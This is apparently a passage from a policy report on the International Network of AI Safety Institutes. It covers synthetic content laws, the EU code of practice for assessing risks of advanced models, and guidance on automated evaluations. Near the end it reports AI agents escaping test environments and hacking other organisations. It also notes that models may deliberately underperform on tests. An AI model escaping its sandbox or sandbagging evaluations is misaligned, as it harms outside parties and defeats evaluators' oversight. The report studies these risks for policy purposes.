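| December 2025 | Announcement of the new name | Measurement and evaluation | Not mentioned |
| February 2026 | Points of agreement and open questions | Automated evaluations | Not mentioned |
| July 2026 | First best practice document | Automated evaluations | Not mentioned |
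| July 2026 | Account of the Seoul meeting | Evaluations, with agents next | Not mentioned |

The agenda got little attention even in the week it came out. The European Commission, one of its nine supporters, covered only the tests of AI agents in its article on the Vancouver meeting. Australia had co-led the agenda, and its Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported on both the agenda and the tests.

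The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources had said the agenda "helps to frame the Network's future collaboration", but there is little sign that it did. In February 2026, UK AISI listed eight points the members agreed on and five questions they had left open. All thirteen concern how to run or report on evaluations. The closest any of them comes to the agenda is a remark that safeguards may work differently across languages and cultures.

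The gap is most noticeable in the best practice document of July 2026, because the agenda's first question was how to evaluate safeguards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science put safeguard testing outside the document's scope and covered only language models, which leaves out most tools for making fake pictures and videos. The document treats safeguards mainly as a complication. If a model refuses to answer, evaluators may underestimate what it can do, so they should record whether the safeguards were on or off. This is sensible advice for measuring ability, but it doesn't help measure how often a model will refuse to undress a person in a photograph.

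The members wrote that they might cover the excluded kinds of testing in later publications. But when UK AISI described the plans after Seoul, it emphasized agents. Three members also published their own articles for the occasion. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems, and France wrote about what to test first when resources are short. Canada, which had led the synthetic content work with Australia, wrote about how much information evaluators should share.

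No known statement announces that the synthetic content track has ended, and the members may still be discussing the subject among themselves.

### AI-made evidence in Canadian courts

Canada still funds research on synthetic content. Its AI safety institute has a research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and one of the programme's first two "Solution Networks" is about synthetic content in the justice system. The team gets $700,000 (presumably Canadian dollars) over two years, according to Brooks in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto and Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo lead the team, with four colleagues from several Canadian universities.

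The project deals with fake pictures and videos submitted as evidence, and with court documents in which a chatbot has made things up. Bagheri pointed out that forging evidence used to take a lot of time and money, whereas now people can do it "at scale and at convenience". Not everybody can afford an expert to examine a suspicious video, so the team wants to build a free, open-source tool for anyone involved in a court case, including people without a lawyer.

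The two problems probably need different methods. If a chatbot has invented a precedent, software can search a database of judgments and find no such case. There is usually nothing to check a fake video of a car park at night against, so the tool would have to rely on signed metadata, watermarks or traces of AI generation, which have the weaknesses described earlier. Brooks does not report which of these the team will use.

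Grossman wants a tool "that knows when it's not sure about its output", which may be the most important part of the design. A detector that has to answer "real" or "fake" every time will mislead the court on hard cases. If it can decline to answer, the court can leave those cases to an expert and will need experts less often. The team would be pleased with a tool that got 50%, 60% or 70% of the way to ruling out synthetic content. That would help a court choose which exhibits to examine more closely, but it would be far from good enough to decide whether someone goes to prison. A litigant without a lawyer may not see the difference, so the wording of the tool's answers matters a lot.

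Brooks wrote at the start of the project and describes plans rather than results. Brooks quotes Evan Solomon as Canada's AI minister, a post Solomon took in May 2025, so the two years cannot end before the middle of 2027.

The agenda calls for research on how people in high-risk settings use detectors, and a courtroom is an obvious example. But Brooks does not connect the project to the agenda or the Network, and Canadian courts would have had this problem without either.

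### Laws on marking and on nudification apps

The EU's AI Act became law in the summer of 2024, before the Network first met. Article 50 requires companies that provide a generator of text, images, audio or video to mark its output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect it as AI-made. Organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must tell people that it is one. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

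These duties started to apply on 2 August 2026, although the EU gave generators already on the market a few more months to add their marks. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act exempts AI tools from the marking requirement if they only help with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user put in. The Network's agenda had left open how much AI editing makes a picture synthetic, and regulators and courts must now decide what counts as "substantially". The duty to disclose deepfakes also doesn't cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If somebody posts a fake video of a neighbour, the only mark the Act requires is the one from the generator, and the audits described earlier found that platforms often ignore such marks.

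The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". What is feasible depends on how well the available watermarks survive the same edits, and there is no agreed test of that. The agenda had called for this kind of benchmark, so the law has, if anything, made the Network's unfinished research more useful.

A voluntary code of practice is supposed to fill in some of the detail. Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission, which published the first draft in December 2025. The drafts combined signed metadata with a watermark, since neither is enough alone, and included fingerprints and logging as further options. The agenda also concluded that no single technique is enough, but this is poor evidence that it influenced the code, because NIST had written much the same in 2024 and most specialists would have agreed.

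The EU took a different approach to sexual images by banning tools instead of labelling their output, which makes sense because labels do so little for victims. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, bans "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. By early December it had been in force for only a few days, too short a time to judge whether it works. The difficult cases will probably be general-purpose image models that can produce fake nudes of real people but aren't sold for that purpose.

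South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell users when a product relies on generative AI and to label what it generates. If the output is hard to distinguish from reality, the label must be clear to the people who see it. Like the EU's rules, the law is aimed mainly at companies that offer AI services, not at private users. The maximum fine for failing to notify users is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That is a very small sum for a large company, so compliance probably depends more on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government than on the fine.

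British lawmakers have concentrated on sexual images. Besides the offence of making tools for child abuse images, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Fortune reported that when the British institute changed its name in February 2025, it said it would no longer focus on the use of AI to spread disinformation.

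In Australia, the national science agency has continued its research on deepfakes, but the new AI safety institute seems to have other priorities. GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* lists tests of the most capable AI systems, alignment research, and a finished project on the risks of AI systems interacting. The institute is also working with the Network on best practice in AI safety. None of these descriptions mentions synthetic content, although Australia co-led the agenda.

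### Why the track faded

The Network may have left the subject to legislators and standards bodies. In November 2024, the European Commission had already called regulation an essential complement to technical work. In 2026, the G7 digital ministers backed the detection of synthetic content in a joint declaration, according to CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety*.

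The dates don't fit this explanation well. The EU had passed its marking duties before the San Francisco meeting, and South Korea's parliament passed its law a month after the meeting. Both governments then supported the agenda in July 2025, so they evidently didn't think legislation had made the research unnecessary. No Network document found so far mentions a handover.

The evidence for a change in US priorities is stronger, at least for the United States itself. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave US CAISI six tasks in June 2025, none about synthetic content. Its evaluations were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick also complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship. The following month, the White House was planning to remove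 references to misinformation from federal guidelines on AI safety, according to WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*. The United States was also the only member not to support the agenda.

Synthetic content includes more than misinformation, and the Trump administration was willing to act against some of it, though through criminal law and rules for platforms rather than through its AI institute. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

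The change of government may also have slowed the Network down. In its 2025 presentation, the Korea AI Safety Institute listed the new US administration among the changes affecting the Network, and noted that nobody had settled who would chair it between the Paris summit and July. That might help explain why the principles didn't appear in the spring. It is a weaker explanation for 2026, when the UK was coordinating the Network and nine members could have continued without the Americans.

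The best-documented explanation is the move to evaluation science, because the Network announced it along with its new name. The UK government argued at the time that people need to trust AI if they are to adopt it. The synthetic content agenda was about whether people can believe what they see and read. Better tests of AI models do little to help with that, though they might well help people trust AI.

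But the announcement doesn't explain why the Network chose to focus on evaluation. American influence may be part of the reason, in which case the two explanations overlap. NIST wrote that the points of agreement published in February 2026 reflected many of US CAISI's efforts, and the best practice document builds on a NIST draft about automated testing. The synthetic content agenda had also borrowed heavily from a NIST report. In both periods, the Network worked on subjects that the American institute was already writing about.

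There is also a more practical reason, which no member has given. The institutes' own staff could do the testing together, and they completed three joint tests in the first eight months. The agenda left most of the work to outside researchers and gave no member a task or deadline, so the track could lapse without anybody deciding to end it.

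## What should a risk assessment of an advanced AI system do?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began its work on risk assessment with the *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), a text of about two pages. It says an assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Few people would object to these qualities, and the statement contains no figures, deadlines or duties. It only becomes clear how to meet the six criteria in a particular case. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is far more detailed and shows one way to apply them.

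### The threshold promises of Seoul

The members traced their statement to several earlier agreements, including the declaration from the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, and work by the OECD and the G7. The most concrete precedents came from the Seoul summit in May 2024, where companies and governments made separate promises about thresholds, the points at which a risk becomes too high.

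The companies acted first, when 16 of them, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu, agreed to voluntary commitments on 21 May. Under AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it had chosen them, and monitor how close its models came to them. If it could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

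A day later, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. They named two kinds of dangerous ability a model might have: giving non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They did not list cyberattacks. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, countries had never before agreed to develop shared thresholds.

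All ten future members of the Network made that promise. When they met in San Francisco six months later, less than three months before the French summit, they mentioned thresholds only as an example. They said an assessment could compare the estimated risk with "tolerance levels or thresholds", and that risk tolerance "can be defined in advance". The 27 governments do not seem to have published a joint proposal in time for the summit.

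### The EU's code of practice

Meanwhile, the EU was turning similar ideas into rules. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms. Companies can meet this duty by following the voluntary code of practice, whose rules on risk are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, or by another method. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

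The chapter and the joint statement have a lot in common, but this doesn't show that one shaped the other. The Commission appointed the lead drafters about nine months before the code came out, so they had probably started work before the San Francisco meeting. The EU AI Office also helped coordinate the joint statement, and both texts followed the Seoul commitments. The chapter names the Network as a possible source of information about risks, if the AI Office endorses it for that purpose, but does not cite the joint statement.

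The joint statement leaves open whether a company, a government institute or somebody else should carry out the assessment. Under the code, the company must assess its own model and report to the AI Office. The code covers models rather than whole AI systems, but companies must consider the software and computing power people are likely to use with the model.

### Actionable

An actionable assessment helps someone decide what to do. The members suggest setting a risk tolerance first and linking levels of risk to specific mitigation measures.

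In this invented example, a company has trained a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Hospitals could use the model to find and repair weaknesses, but criminals could use it to break in. The company chooses to assess one harm, in which criminals exploit a previously unknown flaw, shut down at least one hospital's computers and demand a ransom. Before any testing, it decides that the model should lead to no more than 0.5 additional such attacks a year, or one every two years.

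The company has to judge how many hospital attacks are tolerable in order to decide whether to release the model, though putting a number on them may seem callous. If it waits until it has a finished product and a launch date, it will have a strong incentive to find whatever the tests show acceptable.

Next, the company gathers evidence. Its testers give the model 200 pieces of software with known flaws, and the model finds and exploits 60 of them, or 30%. Chance alone would put the true rate between about 25% and 35%. The company uses a wider range because hospital software may differ from the test set. Other testers try to get round the model's safeguards, and outside experts estimate how many criminal groups would try to use it. The company combines these figures in a risk model:

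| Step | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that would try in a year and could not find such flaws without the model | 20 | 10–40 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 20% | 10–40% |
| Chance that the model then finds and exploits a flaw | 30% | 20–45% |
| Chance that the group completes the attack | 25% | 12.5–50% |
| Additional attacks a year | 0.3 | 0.08–1.07 |

The best estimate is the product of the four figures above it. Multiplying the four high ends would give 3.6 attacks, but all four are unlikely to be that high at once. Three of the ranges extend by a factor of 2 in each direction, and one by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is

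exp(√(3(ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)²)) ≈ 3.55

Dividing and multiplying 0.3 by 3.55 gives the range in the last row.

The best estimate is below the tolerance of 0.5 but the top of the range is above it, so the decision also depends on how sure the company wants to be. It had decided in advance that the top of the range must stay below 0.5, so it can't release the model yet. It restricts the model's hacking abilities to security firms and hospitals that it has vetted, and watches accounts for suspicious use. New tests suggest that only 5% of the groups would now get through, with a range of 2.5% to 10%. The estimate falls to 0.075 attacks a year, with a range of 0.02 to 0.27, and the company releases the model.

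The code requires such a margin, which the joint statement doesn't mention. The margin must allow for tests that underestimate the model, later improvements in the model's abilities, and safeguards that users defeat. The code also requires measurable "risk tiers", at least one of which the model has not yet reached, and forecasts of when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. The companies that signed the code have discussed these forecasts with the Commission, and one idea is to combine them across the industry, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*.

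The code is, however, less strict than the invented company in two ways. First, companies must define their tiers by what a model can do, but adding estimates of risk is optional. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can use a word such as "moderate" instead of a number. That word could cover both 0.3 and 1.07 attacks a year, and the invented company's decision depends on the difference. Second, each company chooses its own tiers. It has to justify them to the AI Office, but the code sets no common level, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

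### Transparent

The members want methods and results to be open "to the greatest extent possible", but they accept safety, privacy and commercial interests as reasons to withhold information. They don't rank these interests or say who should weigh them. A company could therefore claim to be following the statement whether it withheld instructions for an attack or an embarrassing test result.

The invented company could safely publish the harm it chose, its tolerance, its risk model and the resulting range. It should not publish a working attack on any unfixed flaw. Whether to publish the 200 test tasks is harder to decide. Outsiders need them to judge the test's quality, but once the tasks are online, developers may include them in the training data of later models, which could then score well through memorization. Even publishing the 30% result might help criminals choose which model to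 misuse.

The code requires companies to disclose more to the regulator, the AI Office, than to the public. The AI Office gets a report with all the relevant test results, the company's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to show only flattering ones. The company may black out only what national security law requires it to. The public gets a summary without sensitive commercial details, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

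This seems a reasonable way to handle dangerous findings, because somebody outside the company sees them, but it is less satisfactory for commercial secrets. In Seoul, the companies promised to withhold commercially sensitive information from the public only if disclosing it would cause harm disproportionate to the benefit to society. The code's rule on public summaries has no such test, so the older, voluntary promise was arguably stricter on this point.

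### Comprehensive

Comprehensive assessments should consider many possible harms, use several methods, and examine what happens when large numbers of people adopt a system. The members also want the estimates to be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could show them to be wrong. An estimate of 0.075 attacks a year is falsifiable in principle, but such attacks are so rare that the company might need decades to test it. The company would learn more by checking the individual steps, such as how many users get past the safeguards each month.

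The statement partly pulls in the other direction too, because the passage on actionable assessments allows assessors to concentrate on "prioritized risk domains". The sensible reading is probably that they should look briefly at many harms and closely at a few. The code works in this way. Companies must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
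- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people

They must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples include sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent. But a risk counts as systemic only if it comes specifically from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Image generators that are far less advanced can produce such images, so the chapter will probably do little about this risk.

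In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's research service, Vanschoren (2025) writes that a highly capable model is not necessarily high-risk and a less capable one may still be dangerous, which is a reason to use several methods. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should measure "harmful capability uplift", or how much more harm somebody can do with a model than with conventional tools. The invented company could give 40 moderately skilled testers the same target and let half of them use the model. If eight succeed with it and two without it, the model accounts for about six of the eight successes. The estimate would be rough with so few testers, but a benchmark score alone would not show how many people could succeed without the model.

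The two texts differ most on benefits. The members want assessors to consider how AI might help solve other problems, and they mention the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The code's rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable don't include benefits. This could matter a great deal for the invented model, since hospitals might use it to prevent more attacks than it causes. Suppose the company expects its model to prevent two attacks a year. Subtracting those from the 0.3 it expected the model to cause before the extra safeguards would make the model look safer than no model at all. But a company that wants to release a model can easily overestimate its benefits, and the hospitals that repair their flaws may not be the ones the criminals attack. It would be better to report the two figures separately and let the decision-maker weigh them.

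### How much testing is enough?

Assessing another harm or using another method takes more money and time. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to decide how much testing a regulator may demand. Nine of the 22 authors work at the AI Office, but the European Commission notes in *New paper in Science* (2026) that they wrote in a personal capacity.

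They started from proportionality, a principle of EU law, which has three parts. A measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced.

A suitable evaluation gives enough information about the risk. It reflects real conditions, can detect changes in a model's performance, addresses the specific harm and meets scientific standards. A test is of little use if every new model passes it or every model fails it.

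An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation provides at least as much information with less burden. The burden includes computing power, staff time and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. On a graph of information against burden, the necessary evaluations form a line called the Pareto frontier. Any evaluation off that line is wasteful, because the regulator could learn at least as much from a less burdensome one.

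In the balancing step, the regulator then has to choose a point on the line. A riskier model justifies a more demanding test. The company's size also matters, as does whether it caused its own difficulties. For example, a company that left itself only two weeks before a launch would have a weak case for skipping a test that takes four weeks.

Mougan and colleagues applied this to criminals who use a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software, which is very close to the invented case. They compared three existing tests:

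| Test | What the model has to do | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit planted flaws after being shown the relevant code | Lowest |
| BountyBench | Carry out a wider range of tasks in conditions closer to those of security experts | Higher, with several systems to set up |
| CyberGym | Find and exploit a larger and more varied set of flaws from start to finish | Apparently the highest |

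They suggest starting with a cheap test. If a model can't exploit a flaw even when it is shown where to look, it is unlikely to manage a real attack, and testing can stop. Success alone proves little, so the evaluators then move on to more realistic tests until they are confident enough in their estimate. The invented company would have begun with something like HonestCyberEval and paid for its 200 tasks only after the model passed.

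This saves money only if a model that fails the cheap test really lacks the capability. A model may also fail because the testers used poor prompts or because it deliberately underperformed. The code requires strong capability elicitation in the full assessment before release, but it exempts the "lighter-touch" tests that companies run at other times. A weak early test could therefore delay closer testing during development, though it should not replace the full assessment before release.

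The paper helps more with organising the decision than with making it. In the case study, all three tests counted as necessary, so the second step ruled out none of them. The decision then depended entirely on balancing, which the paper leaves open because it requires a judgement about values as well as evidence. The paper gives no costs or minimum scores, and it lists how to measure and compare information and burden among the open research problems.

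### Multistakeholder

The members want people from companies, civil society, universities and government to take part in the assessment and in interpreting its results. Computer scientists should work with experts on the harm in question, and the people a risk may directly affect should also have a say. The statement doesn't cover who chooses these people, whether they may see confidential results, or whether anyone has to respond to their objections.

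In the invented case, outsiders could change the decision. A hospital's IT manager might point out that many hospitals use the same supplier. If a third of successful attacks hit such a supplier and close ten hospitals each, while the rest close one each, the average attack closes four. The company's final estimate of up to 0.27 attacks a year would mean up to about 1.1 hospital closures a year. If the company had set its tolerance at 0.5, the model would have failed. The security experts calculated correctly, but they counted attacks, and patients would presumably care more about how many hospitals close.

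The code requires less of this than the statement suggests. It lists interviews with lay people, surveys and community consultations as ways companies can gather information, but companies may choose other methods. It usually does require tests by independent external evaluators, who must not depend on the company financially or take instructions from it about their conclusions. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on the qualifications and independence these evaluators need. Such evaluators can find errors in the company's tests, but they are less likely to know how a hospital copes without its computers.

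### Iterative

A single assessment before release soon goes out of date. The members want regular assessments during development, before deployment and afterwards, each using information from monitoring since the last. They don't specify how often to repeat an assessment or what event should trigger a new one.

Four months after the invented model's release, somebody publishes a free tool that lets it work on a problem for much longer. The company repeats its tests, and the success rate rises from 30% to 60%. That doubles the estimate to 0.15 attacks a year, with a range of 0.04 to 0.53. The top of the range is now above the tolerance, although the model has not changed. The company has to limit how long the model can work on such tasks, restrict access further or withdraw it.

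Under the code, grounds for updating a risk report include access to new tools, serious incidents and better methods of evaluation. For its most capable models, a company must send the AI Office an update at least every six months. It is exempt if the model and its behaviour have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it is about as safe as a model already assessed. If a model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must send a first report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

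Reassessment helps only if the company can still act on the result, and it cannot once people have downloaded the model. Without the safeguards, the second row of the table would be 100%, which would give 1.5 attacks a year, with a range of about 0.5 to 4.3. Even the low end would be slightly above the tolerance. The assessment of a downloadable model before release therefore has to anticipate years of new tools and further training by other people.

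### Reproducible

The members want assessments documented well enough that independent evaluators can repeat and check them "to the extent possible". They do not promise those evaluators access to any model.

Under the code, companies should give external evaluators adequate computing power, information and time, with 20 working days as a guide for most tests. Where appropriate, evaluators should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed. The company normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.

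Such access is risky because criminals would most like to steal the version without safeguards, and each additional team that works with it could leak it. The code allows evaluators to work on the company's premises or on hardware the company supplies. This reduces the risk, but it means only a few approved teams can check the results. A company doesn't need external evaluators before release if it searched early and found nobody qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

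Even a perfect replication may repeat a mistake. If an outside team reruns the 200 tasks with the company's own prompts and also gets 30%, that confirms the company reported its test honestly. But if another team writes better prompts and gets 42%, that result is a better indication of what criminals could do. The code therefore also requires evaluators to match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model.

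A bigger limit, which neither text really addresses, is that the members want the whole risk assessment to be reproducible, whereas the code's definition of reproducibility applies only to evaluations. In the invented case, the 200 tasks provide only one of the four figures. Even if replication established the 30% beyond doubt, the top of the original range would fall only from 1.07 to 1.00 attacks a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of criminal groups, their skill at getting round safeguards and their ability to complete an attack. Two careful assessors could therefore agree on every test result and still reach different conclusions. They can at least write down their assumptions so that a third person can see where they disagree.

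### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties behind the code since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant companies have signed the code, and the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions. If these are not enough, it can demand information, test a model, require the company to take mitigation measures or to restrict or withdraw the model, or impose a fine up to the same limit as under the marking rules. It can also appoint independent experts to test a model and request access to the source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

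The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

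The first serious dispute concerns cyberattacks by AI agents. During tests in the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations. The European Commission asked both companies for more details in October. It was still assessing their replies on 6 December, and formal investigations could begin that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

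It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because the Act exempts research. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned this. The joint statement and the code call for assessments during development, before a model reaches the market. But a voluntary code presumably can't extend the scope of the law behind it, so the dispute may show how much force that part of the code has.

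The incidents also expose a gap in the invented assessment, in which the company counted only attacks by criminals after release. If its AI model had broken out during the 200-task test and shut down a hospital by itself, the risk model would not have covered it. More precise figures would not have helped, because the mistake was in which harms the company chose to count.

### Agreeing on words before numbers

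Critics can fairly object that the joint statement sets no thresholds and binds nobody. Members "retain flexibility" to conduct and adapt their own assessments, and many of the sentences contain "may", "can" or "as appropriate". A member could never carry out a risk assessment and still not break any promise in the statement. The objection is stronger because the same governments had been more ambitious in Seoul. The companies had promised to publish their own thresholds by February 2025, so the governments were asking less of themselves than of the industry.

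The best argument for the statement is that a threshold means little until people agree on what it measures. In the invented case, a limit of 0.5 could allow the model or rule it out, depending on whether the company counted attacks or closed hospitals, and whether it used the best estimate or the top of the range. Governments would also have struggled to choose a number. Even the EU, whose code is backed by a law and possible fines, left companies to set the tiers.

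This argument would be stronger if the statement defined "risk", "tolerance" and "threshold", and explained whether a tolerance level differs from a threshold. It only describes what a good assessment is like. The code is more useful here because it has a glossary, although it covers only some of the same topics.

The members could also have done more without agreeing on a common level of acceptable risk. Each could have picked one harm, published the level of risk it would accept, and explained how it would measure it. This would not have bound the other members, and the differences between their levels would have shown where they needed to negotiate. Agreeing on wording first was defensible in November 2024, when the science was unsettled and a new American government was about to take office, but the members set no date for moving on to numerical levels of risk.

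## How did the risk assessment work turn into guidance on testing?

The Network does not seem to have published anything more on how to judge the risks of an AI system since its joint statement of November 2024. The closest successor is a 20-page guide to running automated tests on language models, which the members completed in July 2026. The guide is far more specific than the joint statement and should help evaluators avoid some common mistakes. It explains how to produce a score but not how to interpret one.

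### After the joint statement

As the members prepared to endorse the joint statement, the European Commission wrote that it was meant to establish "a shared technical basis", which suggests that the members expected to build on it. There is no known public document on risk assessment from the Paris meeting in February 2025 or the Vancouver meeting that July.

In its article on Vancouver, the European Commission listed the Network's joint testing exercises in San Francisco, Paris and Vancouver but mentioned no new text on risk. The Commission's AI Office had helped to coordinate the joint statement, so the Commission would probably have mentioned a follow-up. The members may still have compared their methods in private.

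The joint tests may have shown the members why a sequel would be hard to write. In the third exercise, on AI agents, they worked on their testing methods as well as the results, because small changes in a test's design can change its outcome considerably. Two institutes could therefore disagree about how dangerous a model is only because they set up their tests differently. By December 2025, according to the UK government, the members had committed to "re-double their shared focus" on the science of measurement.

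### What the members agreed on in February 2026

On 13 February 2026, UK AISI published eight points of agreement from the San Diego meeting and the members' other work:

- Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it, and report that purpose.
- They should describe their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should decide whether they want to know a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly.
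- Even with little money, they should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.
- They should report each evaluation separately, including how they adjusted the model's prompts and settings.
- People who are not specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Evaluators should estimate the uncertainty of their results and use realistic conditions, so that the results hold outside the test.
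- They should consider different languages and cultures.

These points would surprise few scientists in other fields. They are still useful as a minimum standard, because an evaluator who publishes a score without stating the test's purpose, settings or margin of error clearly falls short of them.

The members did not settle what evaluators should prioritise when resources are short, what information they should share, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. They also disagreed about whether evaluations should use risk models.

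UK AISI argued that risk models, at their best, tie an evaluation to a concrete scenario, whereas a test without one may measure only an abstract ability. The objection was that people also run evaluations for reasons unrelated to risk. These two positions hardly conflict. A company can choose a chatbot to summarise its meetings without a risk model, but a government needs one to find out whether a chatbot would help somebody make a nerve agent. The members could have agreed that evaluators need a risk model whenever somebody will use the result to judge a risk. It is odd that they didn't, since the same ten members had endorsed a statement on risk assessment about a year before they met in San Diego.

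### Deciding what to measure

The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests. An evaluator starts with the purpose of the evaluation, such as comparing several models or assessing whether criminals could misuse one for hacking. The evaluator then defines the "measurement construct", the specific ability that the test should measure. For example, "the ability to answer graduate-level science questions" is specific enough to test, but "scientific knowledge" is too vague.

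The evaluator must then justify the claim that the test measures this ability and no other. For example, if a chemistry test has long, badly worded questions, a model may fail because it misreads them. The members therefore recommend measuring the components of an ability separately where possible. They also want evaluators to decide whether a score should predict something in the real world or only describe an abstract ability.

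Most evaluators will begin by surveying public benchmarks, many of which are included in two free software packages, Inspect and Moonshot. The guide advises evaluators to read some of each benchmark's questions, record what it claims to measure, and check whether that claim is accurate. If a benchmark measures something only related to the ability being tested, the guide says to show the connection using expert knowledge, likely uses of the model and "threat models". The suggestion to use threat models is the closest the guide comes to recommending risk models.

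A benchmark also has to be hard enough to tell the leading models apart. Human scores help evaluators interpret a model's score, since 10% may be poor on one test and impressive on another. Evaluators should also consider whether the model saw the questions during training.

The number of questions limits how small a difference a test can detect. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's industry department (ISED) published as a companion to the guide, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on similar questions is 74% to 89%. A second model with 87 correct answers would have an interval of about 79% to 92% by the same method. The two intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

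The guide recommends "power analysis", which means calculating in advance how many questions a test needs. If the two models' true rates were 83% and 87%, and each answered its own random selection of questions, an evaluator would need about 1,250 questions per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The evaluator would usually need fewer if they gave both models the same questions and compared the results question by question.

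The software that grades the answers is often another language model. The members warn that automated grading favours abilities that a machine can easily score over those the evaluator cares about. They want evaluators to justify automating the grading and to check the grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

### Comparable scores

Evaluators should always grade different models in the same way, but they can sometimes vary the prompts. An evaluator who wants to know how well a particular prompt works should give it to every model. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, the evaluator may have to adapt the prompt, because one that suits one model may make another seem less capable than it is.

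The way an evaluator combines repeated attempts also changes what the score means. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on each attempt. It scores about 10% with one attempt per task, and 65% with ten independent attempts if one success is enough. If more than half of the ten attempts must succeed, it scores almost zero. The 65% would matter to a burglar who can try ten times, while the near-zero score would matter to a hospital that needs a reliable answer. The members want evaluators to choose the method that fits their purpose and to report it.

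### Capability elicitation

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because it misunderstood the instructions, refused to answer or gave the right answer in the wrong format. Capability elicitation is meant to rule out the last three causes. The members warn that evaluators will underestimate a model's ability if they do too little elicitation, and may overestimate it if their elicitation is careless.

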